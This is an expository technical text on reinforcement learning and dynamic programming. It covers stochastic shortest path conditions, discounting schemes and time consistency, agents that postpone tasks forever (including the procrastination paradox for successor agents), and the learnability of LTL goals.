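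| | Positive model | Negative model | Convergent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration from 0 | Converges to the value. | Can end too high; correct if each state has finitely many actions. | Can be wrong even in a finite process. |
| One step of policy improvement | Can make the policy worse. | Never makes it worse. | Can make it worse. |
| A policy that no step improves | Optimal. | May be far from optimal. | May be far from optimal. |
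| A conserving policy | Optimal if it is also equalising. | Optimal. | Optimal if it is also equalising. |
| An optimal stationary policy | Exists if any policy is optimal, and in every finite process. | Exists if each state has a conserving action, so always with finitely many actions per state. | Exists if any policy is optimal, and in every finite process. |
| Near-optimal policies | Some stationary policy is within any chosen percentage of the value. | May have to use the date. | May have to use the date. |

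For the last entry, *Markov Strategies in Dynamic Programming* shows that policies that use only the date and the state can get as close to the value as any others if the expected total of positive rewards is finite.

### Policies that never reach the goal

The same problems arise in planning and learning when the agent has to reach a goal. In a stochastic shortest path problem, every action has a cost, the costs end when the agent reaches a target state, and the agent minimises its expected total cost. A policy is proper if it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise.

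Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, use a single state to show what can go wrong. The agent can stay, at a cost of *a* per step, or move to the target, at a cost of *b*. The optimality equation for the optimal cost *J* is *J* = min(*a* + *J*, *b*).

| Cost of staying | Cost of moving | Best policy | Solutions of the equation | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
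| a > 0 | any b | Move | b only | Converges to b from any start. |
| a = 0 | b > 0 | Stay forever, at cost 0 | Every number up to b | Keeps any start up to b and otherwise gives b. |
| a = 0 | b < 0 | Move | Every number up to b | Correct from 0, but keeps any start below b. |
| a < 0 | any b | Stay forever | None | Falls without limit. |

The reward of 1 at the start of this section is the case a = 0 and b = −1, and the fixed bill is the case a = 0 and b = 1. Both become well behaved when the cost of staying, a, is positive.

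In 1991 Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis turned this into general conditions. At least one policy must be proper, and every improper policy must have infinite cost from some state. If there are finitely many states, and the actions are finite in number or satisfy a compactness and continuity condition, these conditions guarantee that the optimality equation has a single finite solution, that value iteration converges to it from any start, and that some proper policy is optimal. In Hordijk's example with the probabilities a and b, if each step in the waiting state costs 0.001, an agent that never leaves has an infinite cost. An optimum now exists, at a of about 0.0011 and b of about 0.033, with a total reward of about 1.94.

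These conditions are still standard. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) assumes them for a robot that has to reach a target, and *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) assumes them for an agent that learns the process as it goes. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also assumes that every cost is strictly positive. In a finite process, positive costs imply the second condition, because any stationary policy that may never reach the target then has infinite cost.

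Bertsekas and Yu drop the requirement that improper policies have infinite cost and look for the best proper policy. They add a small positive cost to every step, which makes every improper policy infinitely expensive, then let the added cost shrink to zero. With the fixed bill, the best proper policy costs 1, and value iteration reaches this cost from any starting estimate of 1 or more. Never paying costs less, but an agent that must complete the task cannot follow that policy.

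When the set of actions is not compact, there may also be no optimal stationary policy. In the blackmailer's problem, which Bertsekas and Yu cite as a classic, the blackmailer demands an amount u above 0 and up to 1 at each step and receives it, but with probability u² the victim then ends the scheme. Demanding the same u every time earns 1/u on average, which is 10 for u = 0.1 and 100 for u = 0.01. Every stationary policy is therefore proper, but none is optimal. A blackmailer who demands 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on has at least a 1/2 chance of never being stopped. Because these demands add up to infinity, the expected total is infinite.

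A learner can get stuck in the same way as value iteration. Suppose an undiscounted Q-learning agent can collect a reward of 1 at any time and starts with an estimate of 5 for waiting. Each time it waits, it receives nothing and returns to the same state, where its best estimate is still 5, so the estimate doesn't change. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it waits forever. A penalty of 0.01 per step or a discount factor of 0.99 would bring the estimate down. In value iteration, the penalty would lower it from 5 to 1 in 400 rounds, and the discount factor would take it below 1 in 161.

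A minimum cost per step also protects an agent whose estimates are slightly wrong. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) considers an agent whose actions each give up at most e compared with the best action, in a process where every step before the target costs at least c. If e is below c, the agent is certain to reach the target, in at most V/(c − e) steps on average, where V is the optimal cost. This holds because each step costs at least c and gives up at most e, so the optimal cost from the agent's state must fall by at least c − e per step on average. With c = 1, V = 20 and e = 0.1, the expected number of steps and the expected cost are both at most 22.2. With e = 0.5, both bounds rise to 40. If c is 0, the agent may wait forever even when e is 0.

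The minimum cost per step also matters for learning. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) uses the fact that if a proper policy's expected cost is at most d from every state, its actual cost exceeds m with probability at most 2e^(−m/(4d)). For d = 10, the probability that the cost exceeds 400 is below 0.0001. If every step costs at least 0.1, a run of more than 4,000 steps costs more than 400, so its probability is also below 0.0001. When the minimum cost is 0, a bound on the total cost does not bound the length of the run.

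According to *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026), the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis guarantee that value iteration, policy iteration and Q-learning eventually converge, but may not be enough to bound how fast they do so. Proofs of such bounds usually assume that every stationary policy is proper, which excludes any task in which the agent could choose to wait forever.

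Designers of learning tasks also have to choose the sign of the reward per step. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) points out that if every step before the end has a positive reward, the policy with the highest total never ends the task, while if every step has a negative reward, never ending it is the worst policy. Discounting can reverse the second ranking. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and finishing the task has a reward of −120. Never finishing gives a total reward of −∞ but a discounted reward of −100 at γ = 0.99, so a discounting learner prefers never to finish. The paper derives a condition on the value of the final state under which the best policy for discounted reward cannot be the worst for total reward.

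## Agents that leave the task to a later self or a successor

The criteria so far apply to a policy as a whole, on the assumption that the agent follows the policy it adopts. An agent may instead make a new plan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. If that action is always to wait, the agent never does the task, even though every plan includes doing it.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

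The growing prize pays (k−1)/k if the agent first acts at step k. Suppose the agent maximizes its total reward over the present step and the next one. At step 1 it can have 0 now or 1/2 at step 2, so it waits and plans to act at step 2. At step 2 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 3, so it waits again. The next prize is always larger than the present one, so the agent always plans to act at the next step and never does. Hutter raised this problem in 2006, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011) work through a version of it in *Time Consistent Discounting*.

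A longer horizon does not help. An agent with a moving ten-step horizon plans at step 1 to act at step 10, and at step 2 to act at step 11, so it never acts. An agent that considers only the present reward does better. It gains and loses nothing by acting at step 1, and if it waits, it takes the prize of 1/2 at step 2. An agent with a fixed lifespan of m steps also acts eventually, because its horizon stays at step m.

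Hutter notes that programs for games like chess often search to a fixed depth, which gives them a moving horizon of this kind. According to Lattimore and Hutter, this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in such games, presumably because few games reward waiting the way the prize does.

### Plans that survive replanning

An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best by its weights at one step is still best by its weights at any later step. People are often time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Economists often model such preferences with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward n steps away the weight 1/(1 + κn). With κ = 0.2 per day, the $110 is worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3 when the $100 is 30 days away. On the day the $100 is available,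 it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7. The agent's preference switches when the $100 is five days away.

Lattimore and Hutter let the weights depend on both the agent's present step k and the step t at which the reward arrives. They prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when, at each step k, its weights on the rewards still to come are a constant multiple of the weights it gave them at step 1. The condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. It is necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of steps 20 and 21 changed over time, one could choose rewards for those two steps such that the agent first prefers one and later the other.

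In a sliding scheme, the weights depend only on the delay t − k. The consistency condition then requires the ratio between successive weights to be the same at every delay. Only geometric discounting, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, has this property, as Strotz showed in 1955. A calendar scheme gives each date a fixed weight. A scheme is consistent exactly when it is a calendar scheme up to a constant factor at each step.

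| Scheme | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Consistent? | Behaviour with the growing prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon of H steps, H at least 2 | 1 if t < k + H, otherwise 0 | No | Never acts |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No | Acts at step 11 if κ = 0.01 |
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | Yes | Acts at step m |
| Geometric | γ^t | Yes | Acts at step 10 or 11 if γ = 0.99 |
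| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | Yes | Acts at step 2 |

The hyperbolic agent in the table takes the prize on the date it chose at step 1, although its scheme is inconsistent. An inconsistent scheme allows endless postponement in some environments but does not cause it in all of them.

An agent that knows its scheme is inconsistent can take its later selves into account. Lattimore and Hutter use game theory to prove that a rational policy exists for such an agent. Suppose the agent with the two-step horizon knows that its later selves will also look only two steps ahead. It should wait if its next self will act, and act if its next self will wait. Acting and waiting selves must therefore alternate, so the agent takes the prize by step 3 at the latest. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights are only slightly inconsistent, for instance because of rounding errors in γ, loses little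 when judged by the standard it had at step 1.

### Looking further ahead with age

The quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)) sum to 1/k from step k onwards and to 1/(2k) from step 2k onwards, so at step k, half of the remaining weight lies on the next k steps. The agent looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. A constant discount factor γ would keep this horizon the same as the agent ages, and a fixed lifetime would shrink it. Hutter remarks that people of age k perhaps don't usually plan more than k years ahead.

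The agent becomes more patient over time without changing its mind. It values a reward at step t+1 at t/(t+2) of the same reward at step t, which is 0.83 for t = 10 and 0.98 for t = 100. It therefore prefers $100 at step 10 to $110 at step 11, but $110 at step 101 to $100 at step 100. It holds both preferences from the start and keeps them, because the ratio depends on the two dates and not on when the agent considers them.

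This patience helps in the wage process, where an agent can return to training at any time. After step 2i² − 2, an agent at level i does better to train now than to work for one step and then train. It therefore leaves level 10 at about step 200 and level 100 at about step 20,000. Training takes a shrinking share of its time, and its average reward tends to 1. An agent with a constant γ stops training for good at some level.

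Hutter's main theorem in the 2006 paper covers all calendar schemes whose weights never rise and have a finite sum. For these schemes, if the average reward so far and the discounted average of future rewards both converge as the agent ages, they converge to the same number. With geometric weights, the discounted average may not converge even when the average so far does. For the reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … and γ = 0.9, the discounted average alternates between 0.526 and 0.474. With quadratic weights it tends to 1/2, which is also the limit of the average so far.

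### A simulated procrastinator

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of several discounting schemes on a simulated agent. The agent knows its environment and plans with Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of computing them all. At each step it can take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always following the path earned 33,000, while always taking the small reward earned 792.

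The experiment with hyperbolic discounting covered eleven values of κ from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set out on the path. It made the same plan 200 times and never set out, so it earned 792. At the other ten values it followed its plans, taking the small reward for κ below 1.8 and the path for κ above 1.8. With geometric discounting, the agent never changed its plan at any γ.

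The paper's values of κ do not fit its formula. A larger κ lowers the weight of late rewards, so it should make the path less attractive, but the simulated agent preferred the path when κ was large. At κ = 1.8, the 1,000 is worth 100 under the formula before the agent sets out, so an agent using the formula would set out at once. The formula does produce endless delay at κ = 10 if the agent plans ten steps ahead. Setting out at once is then worth about 20, taking one small reward first is worth slightly more, and taking only small rewards is worth about 5. The simulation is good evidence that a planner can get stuck in this way, but it is poor evidence about which values of κ cause this.

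### Work tomorrow, play today

Combining two consistent objectives can produce an inconsistent agent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums. The table shows how much a day of each is worth from today's perspective.

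| Days from now | Play | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.219 |

Play is worth more than work today but less on every later day. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, for a total of 3.20. Playing for two days first gives 3.18, working forever gives 3.00 and playing forever gives 1.00. But each day the agent faces the same table, with that day in the top row, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of these four plans.

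Pitis proves that no simple way of combining the objectives avoids this. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and to stay the same from one step to the next. Two plans that are equally good for every objective must be equally good overall, every objective must count, and the method must work whatever the objectives are. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two objectives. Today the agent weighs tomorrow's values as w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂, but tomorrow it will weigh them as w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The two sums always rank plans the same way only if γ₁ = γ₂.

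The proof assumes that the weights do not depend on the past. Pitis drops this assumption and multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step, which in effect replaces a sliding scheme with a calendar scheme. After one day of play, the weight of play is 0.5 and the weight of work is 0.9. A second day of play is worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, the same as when seen from the first day. The agent works from then on and gets the 3.20. It has to remember only one extra number per objective.

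The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day, which Pitis calls a first-period dictatorship. By the tenth day, the agent would choose a day of play only if it gave about 60 instead of 0.5. Pitis objects that preferences change and that a generation should not be stuck with its ancestors' preferences. The problem also affects designers, since a household robot may have to serve two people who discount the future differently.

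He proposes two compromises. In the simpler one, the agent resets the weights every N steps, so it plays on one day in every N. Valued from the first day, this plan loses little. Whatever the agent does afterwards, one day of play followed by 30 days of work is already worth 3.09, which is more than working forever.

The other compromise, historical discounting, mixes some of the original weights back in at every step. A parameter η sets how much of the past remains, from 0 (no repair) to 1 (the full repair). With η = 0.95 and a combined discount factor of 0.9, the agent still plays only on the first day. The weight of play then settles at about a tenth of the weight of work instead of shrinking to zero, so the agent would play again if a day of play gave more than about 2.8.

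Pitis also simulates an agent that gradually comes to value play only if it has not played for nine days. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By the standard of the first day, this schedule is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the full repair, under which the agent never plays again.

### A button that any successor may press

The later self can also be a different agent, such as a program that the first agent writes to replace itself. In the procrastination paradox, each step has its own agent, which can press a button or leave it to the next agent. An agent achieves its goal if it or any later agent presses the button. The timing doesn't matter, so pressing at any step is optimal, and the agents fail only if none of them ever presses it.

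The agents all follow one rule. If an agent can prove that a later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the reasoning that this rule allows:

1. The next agent follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will.
2. Whatever the next agent proves is true.
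3. So the next agent or a later one will press the button.
4. This is a proof that a later agent will press, so the present agent leaves the button alone.

Every agent can reason this way, so no agent presses and the conclusion in line 3 is false. Each agent's proof relies on the next agent's proof, and no proof relies on an actual press. A comment on the post compares this to a proof by induction without a base case. If the chain had a last agent, that agent would press because it would have no successor, so the trust in line 2 would be justified.

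Agents need such trust because they cannot always predict what a successor will do. If the successor is more capable, the first agent has to rely on how the successor reasons without knowing what it will choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a toddler supervising the adult who helps it.

Löb's theorem rules out line 2 if both agents use the same formal system. The theorem states that if a system proves "if this system proves S, then S is true", it also proves S. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) collects cases in which this restriction prevents an agent from doing what it obviously should. In one, an agent knows that another agent reasons correctly and has proved that an action is justified, but cannot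 act on that knowledge.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent either can put off an important task forever or cannot justify replacing itself with even an obviously safe successor. The second problem is known as the Löbian obstacle.

### Chains of theories

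One way around Löb's theorem is to give each agent a different theory, so that each theory proves the next one sound. A theory is sound if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed an infinite chain of this kind in which no theory contradicts itself.

However, none of these theories is sound. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if every theory in an infinite chain includes ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms of arithmetic but contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Yudkowsky presents this general result in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

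The button example shows why. Suppose that each agent reasons with its own theory in the chain. Line 2 of the argument is now a theorem of each agent's theory, so each agent proves that a later agent will press the button. This is false of the ordinary steps, because no agent presses at any of them. The theories are still consistent because "some agent presses" is true in a nonstandard model, where the press happens at one of the extra numbers, a step that no agent reaches.

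The agents can keep a sound chain if they trust their successors less. Fallenstein constructs one in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, another note from the workshop. Each theory proves only that the next one is free of contradiction. This is enough to trust the next theory's proofs of statements such as "at every step, the world still exists", provided that a computer could check each step. If the next theory proved such a statement and it were false, the theory would also prove that it fails at some step, and so would contradict itself. An agent can therefore leave the goal of not destroying the world to a successor, but this argument does not cover a promise that someone will press the button.

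Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong noted that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. An agent that reasons with probabilities can still fail to press the button.

In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the agents consult an oracle that gives the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent must press if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may press or wait if it is 1. The oracle can give probability 1 to a press at some later step and probability 0 to a press at each particular step. These probabilities meet all the requirements, and no agent presses. The probabilities resemble the finitely additive weightings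 of an earlier section, which can give each step weight 0 and all steps together weight 1. Each agent's choice to wait is also conserving, because the value of the button still seems available.

Commenters on the post disagree about whether the paradox matters in practice. One asks why it is a problem at all. The best explanation they can offer is that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that misses this does not yet capture how people reason about such cases. Another answers that AI systems should be able to trust the successors they build, but that a chain of agents with this trust would prove that the button gets pressed when it never is. The first commenter still finds the paradox hard to take seriously intuitively, because infinite situations seem so unlikely.

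### Discounting the button

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of times that agents can pass the task on. If the first agent allows 1,000 handovers and each successor has to reduce the number by one, an agent presses the button after 1,000 handovers at the latest. Any limit works for the button, since it doesn't matter when an agent presses it. For the growing prize, every limit is worse than the next higher one, so there is no best limit.

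Another remedy, which the post credits to a suggestion by Fallenstein, is to require that actions in the distant future have little effect on the total score, as they do under discounting. Suppose pressing at step k is worth γ^(k−1), with γ = 0.99. An agent that leaves the button to its successor can then get at most 99% of what it would get by pressing, so even a valid proof that a later agent will press gives the first agent no reason to wait, and it presses.

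The self-supporting beliefs also disappear. If no agent ever pressed the button, each agent's expected value could come only from its successor, whose expected value, measured from its own step, would have to be 1/0.99 times as large. If the first agent expected a value of 1, the agent 1,000 steps later would have to expect about 23,000, but the button never gives a reward above 1.

Discounting removes the problem by changing the goal. The agents now care when the button is pressed, not just whether it is, because at γ = 0.99 a press at step 1,000 is worth only 0.00004 to the first agent. A participant in the discussion asks whether a wonderful civilisation could last for some finite time, die out, and be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Under discounting, such a length of time always exists. If each step of a flourishing civilisation is worth the same before discounting, one that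 ends after 459 steps gets 99% of the score of an endless one at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, it takes 4,603 steps.

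## A goal that must be met eventually

In the button paradox, somebody had to press the button, but could do so at any step. Computer scientists write goals like this in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer systems. Reinforcement learning researchers have adopted it because a designer may find it easier to state a goal as a formula than to invent rewards that produce the right behaviour.

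### Formulas about endless runs

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, the infinite sequence of states that an agent passes through. It combines statements about single states with the operators F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Operators can be nested, as in GF goal, which means that at every step the agent is at the goal or will reach it later, so it visits the goal infinitely often.

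| Formula | Meaning | Can a finite log show success? | Can a finite log show failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | The agent eventually reaches the goal. | Yes | No |
| G safe | The agent is always safe. | No | Yes |
| GF goal | The agent reaches the goal again and again. | No | No |
| FG up | A pendulum eventually swings up and stays up. | No | No |
| up and X up | The pendulum is up now and at the next step. | Yes | Yes |

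G safe is a safety goal, which requires that something bad never happens. If it does happen, the log up to that point is enough to prove it. F goal and GF goal are liveness goals, which require something good to happen. "Eventually" allows any finite delay and forbids only endless postponement. No finite log can reveal endless postponement, because an agent that has waited a million steps may still reach the goal on the next one.

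A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. For F goal, as for the gambler who had to reach N dollars, this probability equals the undiscounted total reward with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent may therefore again wait forever, because each delay leaves the value it can still achieve unchanged.

### Where an optimal policy exists

In a finite process, some deterministic stationary policy maximises the probability of eventually reaching a goal from every starting state. Other objectives may require memory. Suppose a courier at home can stay there or visit a customer and return, and must make exactly one visit. A policy that depends only on the present state treats being at home the same way before and after the visit, so it cannot ensure that the courier goes exactly once.

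In a finite process, finite memory is always enough for an LTL goal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) outlines the standard method, which pairs the process with an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the relevant part of the history. The method finds every combination of process state and memory from which the agent can succeed with probability 1, then maximises the probability of reaching one of them. This reduces every LTL goal to reaching a set of states.

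With infinitely many states, there may be no policy that maximizes the probability of eventually reaching a target, as in the growing-prize example when the prize is replaced by a chance of reaching the target. Always avoiding a disaster is a problem in the negative model, with a reward of −1 if the disaster occurs, so an optimal stationary policy exists whenever each state has finitely many actions.

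Visiting the goal infinitely often (GF goal) can be harder still. Suppose an agent at level i can either train, which takes it to level i+1, or visit the goal, which leaves its level unchanged but destroys it with probability 2^(−i). Every visit is risky, so no policy satisfies GF goal with probability 1. A deterministic stationary policy either never visits or keeps visiting at one level until the agent is destroyed, so it satisfies GF goal with probability 0. A policy that trains up to level 11, then visits once at each level before training again, satisfies it with probability above 0.999. A policy that instead tosses a coin at each step from level 11 on to choose between training and visiting does as well.

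### Two processes that look the same

So far the agent has known the process. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask what a learner can achieve when it has to discover the transition probabilities by trial. They use a pair of processes, each of which can be pictured as a room with two levers, and the agent must pull one at each step. The good lever leads to the goal with probability p, and the bad lever leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in the room. The processes differ only in whether the left or the right lever is good.

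The formula is F goal. Always pulling the good lever satisfies it with probability 1, however small p is, while always pulling the bad lever satisfies it with probability 0. For any policy, the success probabilities in the two processes add up to 1, because the pull that ends the wait leads to the goal in one process and to the trap in the other. A policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.9 in one process therefore succeeds with probability at most 0.1 in the other.

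A learner that makes N trial pulls sees nothing happen with probability (1−p)^N. It then has no evidence about which process it is in, and in at least one of the two its chance of choosing a near-optimal policy is no better than 1/2. Its overall chance of failure there is at least (1−p)^N/2. To keep that below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1−p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 pulls if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner does not know p, so it cannot tell when it has pulled enough. With a limit of a million pulls, it will observe nothing in 99.9% of cases if p = 10^−9.

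This is possible because a goal that need only be met "eventually" gives full weight to an event that the learner has almost no chance of seeing. At p = 10^−9, the good lever takes a billion pulls on average to meet the goal, but the delay carries no penalty. The safety goal of never entering the trap is just as hard to learn here, for the same reason.

### The theorem and its reach

Yang, Littman and Carbin use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which requires an algorithm to return a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must be enough for every process of that size. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first H steps of a run, for some fixed H, always determine whether the run satisfies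 the formula. In the table above, only the last formula is finitary.

The proof reduces every non-finitary formula to the lever example. Each such formula has a loop of behaviour that, repeated forever, gives one verdict on whether the formula is satisfied, but after any finite number of repetitions some continuation gives the opposite verdict. For F goal, the loop is waiting and the continuation is reaching the goal. For G safe, the loop is staying safe and the continuation is an accident. Yang and colleagues put the loop in the room and the continuation behind one of the levers, so that satisfying the formula amounts to pulling the right lever. For the converse, they turn a finitary formula into a reward problem with a fixed horizon, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

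Rajeev Alur and colleagues published a related result at about the same time, but it shows only that at least one safety goal is not learnable. The stronger theorem covers every formula and identifies exactly which ones are learnable. Both are worst-case results, so an algorithm may still do well in most processes, but no finite amount of experience is enough to certify that it has done well in the one at hand.

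The 2021 experiments test whether existing algorithms depend on p in the way the theorem predicts. They combine five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three learning rules (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA), making 15 algorithms. One task is F goal in the lever process, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The other is F goal on a grid where moves often fail and some cells trap the agent permanently. For each setting, repeated runs estimate the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum, to a standard deviation of 0.01.

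In every case the probability rises from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increases, but the rise takes more samples when p is smaller. The main plot shows an algorithm from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The plotted results are compatible with this guarantee, which doesn't limit how many samples the algorithm may need. The guarantee also requires discount factors close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The experiments cover two small tasks, so they illustrate the theorem but add little support for it. They do show that the difficulty appears at ordinary values of p, not only extreme ones.

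### A discounted reward in place of the goal

A designer might give a reward of 1 for first reaching the goal and discount it, so that a first visit at step k is worth γ^k. Suppose a risky route reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while a safe route is certain to reach it at step 20. Under F goal, the safe route is better because it reaches the goal with probability 1 rather than 0.9. With discounting, the risky route is worth 0.9γ and the safe route γ^20, so the safe route is better only if γ^19 > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9945. At γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.891 and the safe route 0.818.

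Discounting thus makes the agent value speed, which was not part of the original goal. At γ = 0.99, an agent will give up a tenth of its chance of success to arrive 11 steps sooner. Raising γ makes it give up less, but the γ needed for it to choose the certain route rises with the length of that route, to 0.99947 for 200 steps and 0.999947 for 2,000.

By Blackwell's theorem, any one finite process has some γ below 1 high enough to make a discounting agent maximize its chance of reaching the goal, but, as with Denis's distant rewards, no γ is high enough for all finite processes. At γ = 0.99, a 460-step route that is sure to reach the goal is worth less than a gamble with a 1% chance of reaching it immediately, so the agent takes the gamble and reaches the goal with probability 0.01 instead of 1. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a general result by Alur and colleagues that no translation of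 "eventually" goals into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies, or even near-optimal ones.

### Changing what "eventually" means

Several remedies keep the logic but weaken the operator. The simplest is to add a deadline, so that F goal becomes "reach the goal within H steps". This formula is finitary and therefore learnable, but reaching the goal at step H+1 no longer counts as success. In the example with two routes, the gamble is better with a deadline of 19 steps and the certain route is better with 20. The designer has to choose H, and the known bound on the number of samples grows with up to the fourth power of H.

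The lever process shows how a deadline makes the goal learnable. With H = 100 and p = 0.001, always pulling the good lever reaches the goal in time with probability only 0.095, so a learner that always pulls the bad lever counts as near-optimal when ε = 0.1. The guarantee holds because the good lever, which the learner failed to discover, adds little value under the deadline.

Discounted versions of LTL replace the fixed deadline with a gradual one. In geometric LTL, each operator expires at a random time. If the chance of expiry is 0.1 per step, an operator lasts ten steps on average. "Eventually" means before expiry and "always" means until expiry, so a disaster afterwards is not a violation. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives a PAC algorithm for a discounted logic that needs no extra assumptions about the process, because small errors in the transition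 probabilities have little effect on the score. Under ordinary LTL, by contrast, raising the chance of an accident from 0 to 10^−9 per step lowers the probability of being safe forever from 1 to 0.

Logicians have also defined a "prompt" version of "eventually", which requires some bound on the delay but does not fix its size. The two versions differ when requests keep arriving. An agent that answers the first request after 1 step, the second after 2, the third after 3 and so on satisfies "every request eventually gets an answer", but it violates the prompt version because no single bound covers all its delays. The prompt version does not make learning easier. If the agent has to reach a goal only once, any finite delay has some bound, so the two versions agree on every run and the two levers are as hard to tell apart as before. No violation can be detected from a finite log, because a larger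 bound might still hold.

A later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), gives a general condition under which changing the objective restores learnability. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounting at γ = 0.99 meets this condition, with H = 459 for ε = 0.01. F goal does not, because however large H is, two runs can agree for the first H steps without reaching the goal and still score 0 and 1.

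Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, because the learner can ignore whatever happens after step H. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper applies the result to geometric LTL, to the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues at fixed discount factors, and to reward machines, which are automata that give rewards depending on the history. These remedies all make the distant future nearly irrelevant, so an agent that would succeed only in the distant future gets almost no credit.

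### Keeping the goal and weakening the guarantee

Average reward does not devalue late successes, but it cannot always express a goal that must be met eventually if rewards depend only on the present step. A courier who must visit a customer exactly once spends almost the whole run at home, and so has the same average reward as one who never goes. Any such reward scheme that makes the first policy optimal therefore makes the second optimal too.

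A reward machine solves this by recording whether the courier has made the visit. It gives a reward of 0 before the visit, 1 at every step after it, and 0 again if the courier goes a second time. The average reward is then 1 if the courier visits exactly once and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a translation of this kind that preserves optimal policies exists for every LTL goal, and that it is impossible in general without memory. A learner can therefore find optimal policies for LTL goals in the limit. As in the job process, a finite delay does not change the average reward.

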